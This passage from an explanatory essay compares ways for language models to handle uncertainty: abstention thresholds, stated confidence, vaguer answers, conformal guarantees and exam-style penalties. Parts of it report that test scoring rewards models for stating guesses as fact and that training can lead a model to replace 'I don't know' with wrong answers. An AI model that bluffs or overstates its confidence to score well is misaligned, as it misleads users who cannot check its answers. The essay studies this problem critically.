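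The inequality about judging answers still applies to birthplaces, but it gives a much lower figure. If the invented surname gives an 80% probability of one country, and the other 20% is spread evenly over the remaining 194, the cut-off is 1/194, or about 0.5%, and only the likely country is above it. The model judges every answer correctly for the 80 people in a hundred who come from that country, but wrongly judges the true country invalid for the other 20. Its misclassification rate is therefore about 10%, and the lower bound on its error rate is just under 20%, compared with more than 99% for the unknown birthday.

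The theory therefore supports abstaining from near-random guesses much more strongly than from educated ones. It shows that a calibrated model will often state false birthdays, but it gives no reason to withhold a guess that is right 80% of the time.

Some hallucinations look like educated guesses that went wrong. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for the title of Kalai's dissertation, it answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed at Carnegie Mellon in 2002. The real title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", from Carnegie Mellon in 2001. ChatGPT got the university and the field right and missed the year by one. A reader could have learned roughly what Kalai worked on from this answer, but anyone using it as a citation would have cited a dissertation that doesn't exist.

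### Tests that give no credit for abstaining

Post-training could teach a model to withhold such answers, but this would lower its score on most influential tests. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, guessing can't lower the score. Even a randomly guessed birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while abstaining scores zero. The preprint proves more generally that abstaining is never the best response on a test scored this way, whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers.

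In mid-2025, the researchers examined ten prominent tests, most of them from two general leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. They also included SWE-bench, which tests programming, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions from dozens of fields. Nine of the ten gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a hallucination.

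The preprint argues that adding more hallucination tests would do little to change this. If two models had the same knowledge, but one abstained when unsure and the other always guessed, the one that guessed would score higher on nearly every mainstream test, however badly it did on hallucination tests. The researchers therefore want to change the scoring of the tests that developers already care about.

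The survey is small, and only some of the ten tests are about factual knowledge. AA-Omniscience, which does penalize wrong answers, came out later the same year. The survey shows that the incentive exists, but not how strongly it affects training. OpenAI itself says evaluations set the wrong incentives but don't directly cause hallucinations. Developers can evidently resist those incentives, since gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half of SimpleQA's questions.

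### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and abstaining scores 0. If p is the probability that the model's best answer is right, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p)L

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero. That means p > L − pL, or p(1 + L) > L, and so

p > L/(1 + L)

This is the abstention threshold. It is 0% when errors cost nothing, 50% when L is 1, 75% when L is 3, and 90% when L is 9. A test designer can also start from a threshold t and set the penalty at t/(1 − t). (The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

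Here is the expected score from answering each of the three questions about the woman with the unfamiliar name:

| Best guess | Chance that it is right | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| City | 15% | +0.15 | −0.70 | −2.40 | −7.50 |
| Birthday | 0.3% | +0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |

With no penalty for errors, the model should answer all three questions, including the one about the birthday. At a penalty of 1 or 3 points it should name only the country, and at 9 it should abstain on all three. The country guess is worth giving if the penalty is below 4 points, and the city guess if it is below about 0.18.

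So the rule allows some educated guesses and forbids others, based only on the probability of being right. It treats a half-remembered fact with a 60% chance of being right the same as an inference with a 60% chance. A guess can be much better than a random pick and still not be worth giving, as with the city guess when the penalty for an error equals the reward for a right answer.

The best argument for the rule is that it makes flat answers trustworthy.

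If a model's probabilities are accurate and it follows the rule at a penalty of 3, every answer it gives has more than a 75% chance of being right. Readers can rely on that without seeing a percentage or interpreting a "probably".

A model that abstains from a specific answer can also give a vaguer one. Under the preprint's proposal, the model should give the most useful response it is confident enough in. If someone asks for the woman's city of birth and the threshold is 75%, the model could name her likely country instead. A test that accepts only the city would give no credit for this, but a person might well find it useful.

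### Chow's rule

The threshold rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow published it in 1970 for pattern recognition, in which a program sorts inputs such as images into categories. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) explains that the program rejects an input when even its most likely category has a probability below a fixed threshold. A slower procedure, such as a human check, then handles the rejected inputs.

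Chow's threshold depends on three costs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives the ratio that determines it:

(cost of abstaining − cost of being right) ÷ (cost of being wrong − cost of being right)

If abstaining costs 0, a right answer costs −1 and a wrong answer costs L, answering is worthwhile only when the probability of error is at most 1/(1 + L), which means the probability of being right is at least L/(1 + L). *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule for any number of possible answers. If an error costs 1 and abstaining costs c, the program should abstain when its top probability is at most 1 − c. The two versions give the same threshold when c is 1/(1 + L).

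To follow the rule, a model only has to determine whether its chance of being right is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of an 80% threshold, where it makes no difference whether the probability is above 88% or above 96%. The rule is therefore less demanding than asking a model to state a percentage with every answer.

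Abstaining below a stated threshold can still work badly when a model's confidence is inaccurate. Suppose a model assigns 85% confidence to answers that are right only 65% of the time, and a right answer earns 1 point while a wrong one loses 3. The model will give those answers because its confidence implies an average gain of 0.40 points, but it will lose 0.40 points on average. This is a practical problem because post-training tends to make models overconfident.

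Fumera and colleagues showed that when the probabilities contain errors, there may be no single threshold that produces the best decisions. They proposed a separate threshold for each category and tested this on images of farmland near Feltwell, England, using two programs that identified the crop or soil in each pixel. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy at the rejection rates they examined, up to 20%. However, they chose the thresholds on the test data, which favours the method with more thresholds to adjust. A single threshold would have the same problem with a language model that is more overconfident about dates than about people.

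### Showing the model the scoring rule

Some human exams and earlier hallucination tests already penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add the proposal that the penalty be stated in the question itself. They suggest an instruction to answer only above a given level of confidence, followed by the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know".

When a test doesn't state its penalty for wrong answers, a model has no basis for choosing how cautious to be. A model suited to a penalty of 1 point will score lower than one that answers more often if there is no penalty, and lower than one that abstains more often if the penalty is 9 points. When the test states the penalty, the best policy is always to answer if the chance of being right is above the corresponding threshold and otherwise abstain. The preprint calls this behavioral calibration. Testers can check for it by varying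 the threshold and measuring how a model's right and wrong answers change, without asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage. The exact thresholds matter less once they are explicit, and the preprint suggests that they could be random.

Kalai and colleagues tried this approach, which they call an open rubric, in the *Nature* article. They gave four frontier models all the SimpleQA questions and compared scores with the rule hidden and with the rule stated. They also used a consistency check that compares two sampled answers from the same model to the same question. Without the check, scores were negative at penalties of 3 and 9.

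A negative score is worse than the zero a model would get by abstaining on every question. A model scores below zero at a penalty of 3 only if fewer than 75% of the answers it gives are right, and at a penalty of 9 only if fewer than 90% are. That happens easily on questions as hard as SimpleQA's. A model that got 71% right, as Gemini 3 Pro did, and answered the rest wrongly would score −16 points per hundred questions at a penalty of 3, and −190 at a penalty of 9.

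Comparing two samples takes little compute and can catch near-random guesses. If a calibrated model picks its answers at random according to their probabilities, it will name the same unknown birthday twice only once in 365 attempts. Educated guesses are harder to catch. The same model would name the likely country twice in 64% of attempts (0.8 × 0.8), and the country would still have only an 80% chance of being right. That chance is high enough to justify answering at a penalty of 3 but not at 9, so two matching answers aren't enough to tell whether the model should answer.

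### When nobody states a penalty

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold. Somebody asking a chatbot where a singer was born doesn't add that a wrong answer would do three times as much harm as a right one would do good. The developer then has to choose a default, and so faces the trade-off that the open rubric removed from testing. According to OpenAI's preprint, the ideal penalty would reflect an error's likely harm, but this is impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users.

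The rule is also harder to apply to long replies. The preprint counts a biography with any false statement as an error, though it acknowledges that degrees of error would make more sense. If a biography contains ten independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%. A model that applied even a 50% threshold to the whole text would have to abstain, although it could expect nine of the ten claims to be true. Applying the threshold to each claim would avoid this, but the model would then have to decide which claims to leave out.

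Scoring every reply as right, wrong or "I don't know" ignores the size of an error, so a birthday that is off by a day loses as many points as one that is off by six months. It also has no category for hedged replies such as "I would guess". The preprint calls the three categories a "false trichotomy" but defends them as an improvement on just right and wrong because they allow for abstaining. However, a wrong guess loses the same number of points whether or not it is hedged, so training on such scores doesn't encourage a model to hedge, even when the user would want it to.

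## The case for giving the guess and saying how sure it is

Suppose a model has 60% confidence in each of its answers to a hundred questions, and this confidence is accurate. Sixty of the answers are right and forty are wrong, but nothing shows which. If the model abstains on all hundred, it avoids forty errors but discards sixty correct answers. If it answers them all without hedging, it gives the sixty correct answers but also states forty falsehoods as fact. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use this example to argue that the model should instead give all hundred answers and mark them as uncertain.

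They too reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors, so they don't count an error that comes with "I'm not sure, but." Giving a guess and saying how sure it is therefore reduces hallucinations partly by definition. If forty of a hundred answers are wrong, adding hedges leaves the same forty wrong. The real benefit is that the warning lets readers decide whether to use the answer.

Whether a guess is worth using depends on how much harm an error would do. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, and each right answer is worth one point. A genealogist looking for leads to check might lose only half a point for each wrong answer, and would gain 40 points overall (60 − 20). Someone filling in a passport application might lose 4 points for each, and would end up 100 points down (60 − 160). A single abstention threshold can't suit both of them. If the model states its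 confidence, the genealogist can use the answers and the applicant can ignore or check them, and neither has to tell the model the penalty for an error in advance. This only works if people read a hedge at its intended strength, which they may not.

### What abstention costs

Abstaining would lose few correct answers if a model's confidence separated its right answers sharply from its wrong ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this separation. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help pick out the errors.

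Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, to show how many correct answers a model loses by abstaining when unsure. The confidence scores were well calibrated, but right and wrong answers often had similar scores, as they do in real models. Cutting the wrong answers from 25 to 5 per hundred questions meant discarding 52% of the correct ones. The model would then give about 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so roughly one in eight of its answers would still be wrong. With the best separation between the scores of right and wrong answers that they found in published studies of realistic factual questions, the same cut would discard about 28% of the correct answers. The simulated scores are invented, so the simulation illustrates the trade-off but doesn't measure it in any particular model.

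When a model's confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones well, abstention discards many correct answers, and hedging becomes less useful too. A reader who sees "about 60%" beside each of a hundred answers can't tell which forty to distrust, so hedging every answer equally tells the reader almost nothing. Hedging still wastes less than abstention because the reader gets an answer they can use, even if it has only a 60% chance of being right.

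### Matching words to confidence

Yona and colleagues aim for what they call faithful uncertainty, where the firmness of each claim matches the model's own confidence in it. To measure this, researchers need one number for firmness and another for confidence.

They estimate the model's confidence by asking the same question repeatedly:

confidence = 1 − (answers that contradict the claim ÷ all repeated answers)

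The other number, decisiveness, is the probability that a reader would give the claim on the basis of the wording alone. In practice, another language model estimates it. The faithfulness of a reply is then

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

with the average taken over the claims in the reply.

For example, suppose a model says that a woman comes from Portugal, and 12 of 20 repeated answers agree while 8 name other countries, so its confidence is 0.6. If "She is from Portugal" has a decisiveness of 1, it scores 0.6 for faithfulness. "She is probably from Portugal", with a decisiveness of 0.7, would score 0.9. A reply hedged so heavily that readers gave it only a 0.2 chance of being true would also score 0.6, because the measure penalizes too much hedging as much as too little.

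A plain average of these scores would be misleadingly high for a model that has high confidence in nearly every answer and always uses confident wording. The usual measure, called cMFG, therefore gives equal weight to each level of confidence. A model scores 1 if its wording matches its confidence perfectly and 0.5 if the two are unrelated. According to Yona and colleagues, the best current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

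Faithfulness is how well a model's words match its own behaviour, whether or not the answer is true. Linguistic calibration, a related aim, also depends on whether the answer is true. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) describes one version, in which a statement of confidence should let readers make well-calibrated predictions of their own.

### How well hedging words track confidence

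Models do poorly at expressing uncertainty faithfully, even with instructions designed to help. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models from 2025 and early 2026 with such instructions on ten sets of tasks. On a refined version of cMFG, a measure of faithfulness, GPT-5 scored 0.61, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70.

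These scores depend on how people understand hedging words, but a model might use the words differently. If it always wrote "perhaps" when it was 90% sure, a reader could learn to interpret "perhaps" as 90%. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models on 11 datasets for this kind of consistency. For each hedge, they averaged the model's confidence over the sentences containing it, then checked how well this average predicted the model's confidence when it used the same hedge elsewhere.

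On new questions from the same dataset, the predictions were off by 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. On other datasets they were off by 12 to 29 points, and GPT-5's error rose from 11 points to 26. The averages for different hedges were also close together, although the models' confidence ranged from near 0 to near 1.

Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order across datasets, but much of this consistency came from sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those out, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it hardly changed for the small Qwen3-1.7B. So for most of these models, whether a sentence contains a hedge is a better guide than whether the hedge is "probably" or "perhaps".

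Part of the difficulty is turning a probability into words. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested this separately from self-knowledge by giving nine models, including GPT-5.4, predictions from an imaginary forecasting system. The models had to describe each forecast with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". They usually chose the same phrase for the same input, but they didn't reliably use stronger phrases for higher probabilities. Putting the exact probability in the prompt didn't solve the problem. Most of the nine models were small, and the scoring penalized models for leaving phrases unused, so this is weaker evidence about the largest models.

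Models that reason at length before answering have the same trouble. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hard problems in subjects including mathematics, science and law. Reasoning training didn't by itself make the models' wording more faithful to their confidence, and instructions that had helped ordinary models mostly didn't help these.

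They also found that the answer depends on how one measures confidence. On the same pieces of reasoning from Humanity's Last Exam, QwQ-32B's average confidence in its steps was 0.82 when they estimated it from the network's internal states, 0.70 from repeated sampling and 0.61 from token probabilities. A faithfulness score based on only one of these methods therefore deserves some caution, including most of the scores above, which rely on repeated sampling.

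### Rewarding an honest percentage

A model can avoid ambiguous words by stating a percentage, and training can make the percentage more accurate. Fixed examples of hedged answers are an awkward way to do this, because whether "I'm not sure" is the right answer depends on what the model knows, which changes during training. Yona and colleagues also warn that a model could learn to hedge whenever a question mentions somebody obscure, without drawing on its own confidence.

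Reinforcement learning gets round the first problem by scoring the model's current answers. The usual reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, ignores confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after each answer, and used this reward instead:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 article on weather forecasting. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

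p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. The average reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Here is the expected reward for the three guesses about the woman with the unfamiliar name:

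| Best guess | Chance that it is right | Honest confidence | Claims 50% | Claims 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 80% | +0.64 | +0.55 | +0.60 |
| City | 15% | +0.02 | −0.10 | −0.70 |
| Birthday | 0.3% | 0.00 | −0.25 | −0.99 |

An answer given with 100% confidence earns the same reward as an answer with no stated confidence under a rule that deducts one point for an error. If the model states its confidence honestly, a guess never has a negative expected reward, however unlikely it is to be right, so the model needs no abstention threshold. The drawback is that the reward doesn't discourage useless guesses, such as a birthday offered with 0.3% confidence.

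Some rules that reward honest probabilities would fail here. A common alternative penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Under that rule, an honest 15% guess at the city would have an expected reward of −0.27. The model could do better by naming a place that was certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence, which would score zero. The Brier penalty removes this incentive because it never exceeds the one point given for a right answer.

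Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer from partial information. On questions of this type, it was right 62.1% of the time, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 3 percentage points. A model trained with the usual reward was right 63.0% of the time, but its gap was 37 points, and telling it to analyse its uncertainty reduced the gap only to 34.

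The benefit shrank on unfamiliar material. Across six other sets of questions, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 21 points, compared with 46 after the usual training and 40 before either kind of training. A 21-point gap is still too wide for readers to take the percentages literally. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true.

Liu and colleagues converted percentages into verbal hedges. They first trained small models to put a percentage on each sentence, mainly rewarding percentages that matched the model's confidence under repeated sampling. They gave extra reward when the model also correctly judged how faithful its percentages were. A second model then rewrote the text, choosing hedges from a fixed list that matches phrases to percentages. With this list, models don't have to translate percentages into words by themselves,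 which they do badly.

After training on only 2,000 questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.82 for the faithfulness of its hedged replies across the ten sets of tasks, up from 0.60, and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83, up from 0.54. Both scored higher than the much larger GPT-5 and Gemini models, and neither lost accuracy. So the leading models' low scores don't show that models can't learn to hedge faithfully.

### Less specific answers

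A reader of "Probably 10 March 1879" can't tell whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, use this example to argue for answers that are only as specific as the model's knowledge. If a model gives several different birthdays for Albert Einstein, all in 1879, it should answer "1879".

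They score a correct answer by how far it narrows down the possibilities. For dates, the score is

log(1,000 ÷ width of the answer in years) ÷ log(1,000 ÷ width of a day in years)

An exact date scores 1 and a whole millennium scores 0. A wrong answer loses one point however vague it is, and an abstention scores 0. Suppose a model is asked when somebody died, and its chances of being right are as follows (the chances are invented):

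| Answer | Chance that it is right | Score if right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 1847 | 10% | 1.00 | −0.80 |
| 1847 | 60% | 0.54 | −0.08 |
| The 1840s | 90% | 0.36 | +0.22 |
| The nineteenth century | 99% | 0.18 | +0.17 |

The decade is the best answer here. The century is safer but gives away too much information, and both are better than abstaining.

To train this behaviour, Ellinger and Groh asked each of four models for the birth and death dates and places of well-known people, 20 times per question. They trained each model to give the most specific answer that at least 16 of its replies supported, or to say "I don't know" when the replies had too little in common. They also added other questions and checked whether the model could pick out a correct answer to each from among wrong ones.

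These are the average scores for dates, multiplied by 100. The last column shows what happens if every answer from the untrained model is cut to one fixed level, usually the year:

| Model | Before training | After training | Fixed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −74 | +3 | +3 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −24 | +30 | +15 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +20 | +38 | +29 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −3 | +16 | +30 |

Training helped every model with dates, but for Gemma, the largest, the crude rule of never giving a date more specific than the year worked better than training. This comparison somewhat favours the rule, because the researchers chose the year as the fixed level after seeing the test results. With places, training raised the scores of the three smaller models and slightly lowered Gemma's.

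On other kinds of question, Gemma's answer was better before training than after in 1,103 cases, by one measure. In 916 of these, the original model abstained and the trained model gave a wrong answer. Training a model to give vaguer answers can evidently also train it to stop saying "I don't know".

Long texts offer more room for this approach. In February 2023, Google's chatbot Bard said the James Webb Space Telescope took the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. This was wrong, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value afterward. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, point out that the claim would have been true without the word "first".

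Goren and colleagues split a text into single claims and have the model rate its confidence in each. For every claim below a threshold, the model writes several vaguer versions and rates those too. The method keeps the most specific version that passes, or drops the claim if none does, and the model then joins the remaining claims into a new text. To measure how much information the text keeps, Goren and colleagues count how many people in Wikidata fit each claim, and claims that fit fewer people score higher. "Born in London" fits 20,313 of about 12.4 million people and scores 0.39, while "born in England" fits 135,340 and scores 0.28.

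They used five models to compare this with deleting doubtful claims. When both methods kept the same amount of information, the vaguer texts contained fewer errors. Averaged over the levels of information that both methods could reach, the error rate was 21% lower for biographies and 13% lower for other subjects. The largest reduction was 36%, for GPT-5.2's biographies. This supports the claim that abstention wastes information, even when the model abstains on one claim at a time.

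### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal methods set the confidence threshold from a sample of questions whose answers people have checked, instead of trusting the model's own percentages. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that deletes claims.

For each checked question, the method finds the lowest threshold that would remove every false claim from the model's reply. Suppose there are 99 questions and the target is for 90% of replies to contain no false claims. The method sorts the 99 thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the 90th. If a new question comes from the same source, the threshold it needs is equally likely to fall anywhere in that order, so the 90th threshold has at least a 90% chance of being high enough.

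The argument holds even if the model is badly overconfident. Poor confidence scores raise the threshold, so the method deletes more true claims. A reply with no claims left also counts as free of errors, and Chen and colleagues found that strict targets often produced empty or nearly empty replies.

Vaguer claims can reduce this loss. Goren and colleagues set a target for the share of false claims, then use a similar procedure to choose the threshold for their vaguer texts. In their tests, the actual share stayed close to the target, with some variation because the checked samples were small.

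Either kind of guarantee applies to the average over many questions like the checked ones. A threshold set using biographies of famous people guarantees nothing about obscure people, for whom a model has to guess far more often. Chen and colleagues found that the guarantee failed when the new questions differed from the checked ones or when misleading material appeared among the sources. A chatbot that answers questions on every subject can't easily ensure that new questions resemble the checked ones.

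### Confident and wrong

A model's words can match its confidence perfectly even when its answer is wrong. If it gives the same false answer in 20 out of 20 attempts, stating that answer without hedging gets a faithfulness score of 1. Yona and colleagues accept this and call such errors "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix. They also think this separation from correctness makes the aim achievable, because a model can match its words to its own confidence without any test of whether that confidence is justified.

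That reply is fair for an isolated false belief, but less convincing when the confidence is inflated. The example of the hundred answers works because exactly sixty of them are right, and faithfulness doesn't ensure that. If a model faithfully reports 85% confidence in answers that are right only 65% of the time, the reader will expect 15 errors in a hundred and get 35.

The problem especially affects educated guesses. A model that always picks the most common country for a surname will give the same answer every time, so repeated sampling makes its guess look like firm knowledge.

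Rewards based on whether answers are true, like Damani and colleagues', deal with the problem more directly, but they can conflict with faithfulness. Liu and colleagues trained for both aims and describe some trade-off as unavoidable. When they added the extra credit for accurate self-judgement, Llama's faithfulness rose from 0.77 to 0.84, but its confidence matched the truth less closely, with the Brier score rising from 0.20 to 0.26. Both measures improved in Qwen3-8B.

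None of this favours abstention, though, because a model that abstains below a threshold relies on the same confidence. An answer whose confidence is inflated to 85% passes a 75% threshold and reaches the reader with no warning. A reader who sees "about 85%" has the wrong number but at least knows the answer might be false.

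## The case for answering with a best guess

A model could also give its most likely answer, without saying "I don't know" or stating its confidence as a percentage. The most developed arguments for always answering are about students taking exams. Examiners have deducted points for wrong answers since the early 1900s, and researchers who study exams have long disagreed about whether they should.

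### The correction for guessing

A student who knows nothing can expect to get a fifth of the questions right on a test with five options per question. Examiners who want the score to reflect knowledge can subtract the points that luck should add. If each question has C options, a blind guesser gets C − 1 answers wrong for every one right, so the examiner deducts one point for every C − 1 wrong answers. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, gives the rule as

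score = R − W/(C − 1)

where R is the number of right answers and W the number of wrong ones. Blanks count as neither. A student with 25 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 13 blanks on a five-option test scores 25 − 12/4, or 22.

The penalty for a wrong answer shrinks as the number of options grows. The cell biology exam in *Certainty-based marking in a formative assessment improves student course appreciation* deducted a full point on two-option questions but only a quarter of a point on five-option questions.

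In *Revising the SAT To Make It Even Worse*, Jim Loewen defended this penalty when the SAT, the American college admission test, was about to drop it. He imagines a student called Ernie who marks "B" for all 100 questions without reading them. Ernie gets about 20 right and 80 wrong, and the quarter-point penalty brings his score to zero. Without the penalty he keeps his 20 points, which is more than a careful student who answers only 15 questions can earn. But the careful student has no reason to leave blanks without it either. If she got her 15 right and guessed blindly on the other 85, she could expect 17 more right answers and a score of 32.

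Even if everyone guesses, some people are luckier than others, and VoxEU, an economic research website, describes this as noise that makes exam scores less precise. In *Formula Scoring and Validity*, Lord (1962) calculated how much validity a test loses without a correction for guessing. The loss was generally small when expressed as a correlation, but not necessarily small when expressed as the number of questions the correction could save.

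### What partial knowledge is worth

With a quarter-point penalty, a blind guess among five options is worth nothing on average, so a guess that draws on any real knowledge is worth something. A student who can rule out two of the five options has a one in three chance of picking the right answer from the rest. The expected score is

1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6

On twelve such questions, the student can expect four right answers and eight wrong ones, for a gain of two points, compared with zero for leaving all twelve blank.

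| Options ruled out | Chance of being right | Expected points | Expected value if a lost point feels twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0 | −0.20 |
| One | 25% | +0.06 | −0.13 |
| Two | 33% | +0.17 | 0 |
| Three | 50% | +0.38 | +0.25 |

Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, show that for anyone who wants the highest expected score, answering is always at least as good as leaving a blank. They argue that adequate instructions are very hard to write for students who have other goals or misjudge their own uncertainty. They therefore favour number-right scoring, which gives a point for each right answer and deducts nothing for wrong ones.

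The blogger Scott Alexander makes the same case less formally in *Shut Up And Guess*. His example is a true-or-false test that deducted half a point for each error, so a random guess still gained a quarter of a point on average. He put the chance of losing points overall after thirty such guesses at just over 2%. A friend declined to guess on moral grounds but guessed freely on another test that had no penalty. Alexander concluded that the friend was afraid of losing points and had used the moral objection to justify this.

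### Why people leave questions blank

Under the correction, students lose nothing on average by leaving a question blank if they would otherwise have guessed at random. *A test of Frederic Lord's premise relative to formula scoring* explains that Lord's 1975 defence of the penalty assumed students leave only such questions blank. When they do, the corrected score is more reliable than a count of right answers. In *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring* (1974), Lord had already called the idea that students either know an answer or guess at random "usually totally implausible".

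Many students seem to leave more blanks than Lord's condition allows. One explanation comes from prospect theory, in which people making risky decisions weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests* applies this theory to exams. The last column of the table above covers a student who feels each lost point twice as strongly as a gained one. That student would leave a question blank after ruling out one option and would be indifferent between guessing and leaving it blank after ruling out two.

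Baldiga (2014), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, gave participants practice questions from SAT history tests. When wrong answers carried no penalty, everyone answered every question. When there was a penalty, women answered significantly fewer questions than men, although the two groups knew the material equally well and were equally confident. Differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap. Among people with the same knowledge, those who skipped questions scored significantly lower.

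Chile's removal of the penalty for wrong answers from its national college entrance exam allowed a test on a much larger scale. Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap in test scores*, found that the change reduced a large gender gap in skipped questions. It also narrowed the gender gap in scores, mainly among high-performing students.

Medical exams that let students answer "true", "false" or "abstain" show a similar pattern. *Evidence of gender bias in True-False-Abstain medical examinations* looked at 15 exams with large gender differences. Women abstained 3% more than men and had 3% fewer correct answers, with no significant difference in wrong answers. If the women had abstained only where they would otherwise have guessed at random, about half of the men's additional answers should have been wrong. So either the women would have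 got most of those questions right or the men knew more, but we can't tell which from these figures.

Not every study finds that penalties disadvantage women. In *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, Funk and Perrone (2016) gave more than 500 Spanish undergraduates a microeconomics exam and randomly varied which questions carried a penalty. Women did better than men on both the penalized and unpenalized questions, and their lead was larger on the penalized ones. Attitudes to risk affected how students answered but not their overall scores. Students may also lose few marks by leaving questions blank, since some estimates suggest they would have answered those questions correctly at a rate equal to or only slightly above chance.

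Examiners can also give credit for partial knowledge directly, by having students cross out the options they believe are wrong. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* found that students left fewer blanks with this method than when wrong answers lost points. On an exam with a gender difference in blanks, the method also reduced that difference. It lets students show what they know without claiming more, as models can with the vaguer answers that Ellinger and Groh trained them to give.

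### Why the SAT dropped its penalty

The SAT used the quarter-point penalty for wrong answers until its redesign in 2016. The College Board, which runs the test, explains in *Test Specifications for the Redesigned SAT* (2015) that counting only right answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, encourages students to give their best answer to every question. It also wanted to make the test more straightforward and remove the need for strategies unrelated to the skills being tested. In the same redesign, it cut the answer options from five to four because its research showed that the fifth added little.

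The College Board still advises most students to guess, especially if they can first rule out one or two options. But according to its *SAT with Essay Understanding Scores* (2025), scoring is no longer a simple count and now takes account of each question's difficulty and the probability that a student is guessing, judged from the pattern of answers.

There is a good argument for making language models guess when the aim is to compare what they know. On SimpleQA, for example, o4-mini's lead in accuracy over gpt-5-thinking-mini disappeared once both models had to guess. A penalty for wrong answers would have mixed knowledge and caution in one score, as it does with students.

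The case against penalties is weaker for models than for students in one respect, though. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), which applied six scoring schemes from education to 31 language models, points out that test anxiety has limited the use of such schemes in schools but doesn't affect models. Developers can also train a model to follow a stated threshold, while examiners can do little about a student's fear of losing points.

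### Where the comparison with exams breaks down

The penalty for a wrong answer on an exam offsets lucky guesses and doesn't depend on the harm the answer might cause. If an examiner applied the same formula to an open question about someone's birthday, with 365 possible answers, the penalty would be 1/364 of a point. A model could then give a false birthday 364 times out of 365 and break even. This would correct fairly for luck, but it wouldn't protect someone who needs the date for a form. Budescu and Bar-Hillel's advice to answer follows from this kind of formula, so it doesn't carry over to penalties that reflect the harm of being misinformed.

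An open question also has far more wrong answers than a five-option one. The student starts with a 20% chance and can improve it by crossing out options, while a model has to come up with the candidates itself. When gpt-5-thinking-mini had to guess on SimpleQA, its extra answers were right less than half as often as a blind guess among five options. Even under the SAT's mild old penalty, those answers would have lowered its score by about 8 points per hundred questions.

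Some educated guesses do much better. With a quarter-point penalty for wrong answers, naming the likely country of the woman with the unfamiliar surname would gain 0.75 points on average, while naming the city would lose 0.06. The exam argument therefore supports guessing her country, but not answering every question.

The biggest difference between a student's guess and a chatbot's is who reads it. An examiner has the answer key and expects some answers to be guesses, so a student's guess deceives nobody. People usually ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer, so they can't check its reply, and a guess stated as fact can mislead them.

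### Questions that call for an estimate

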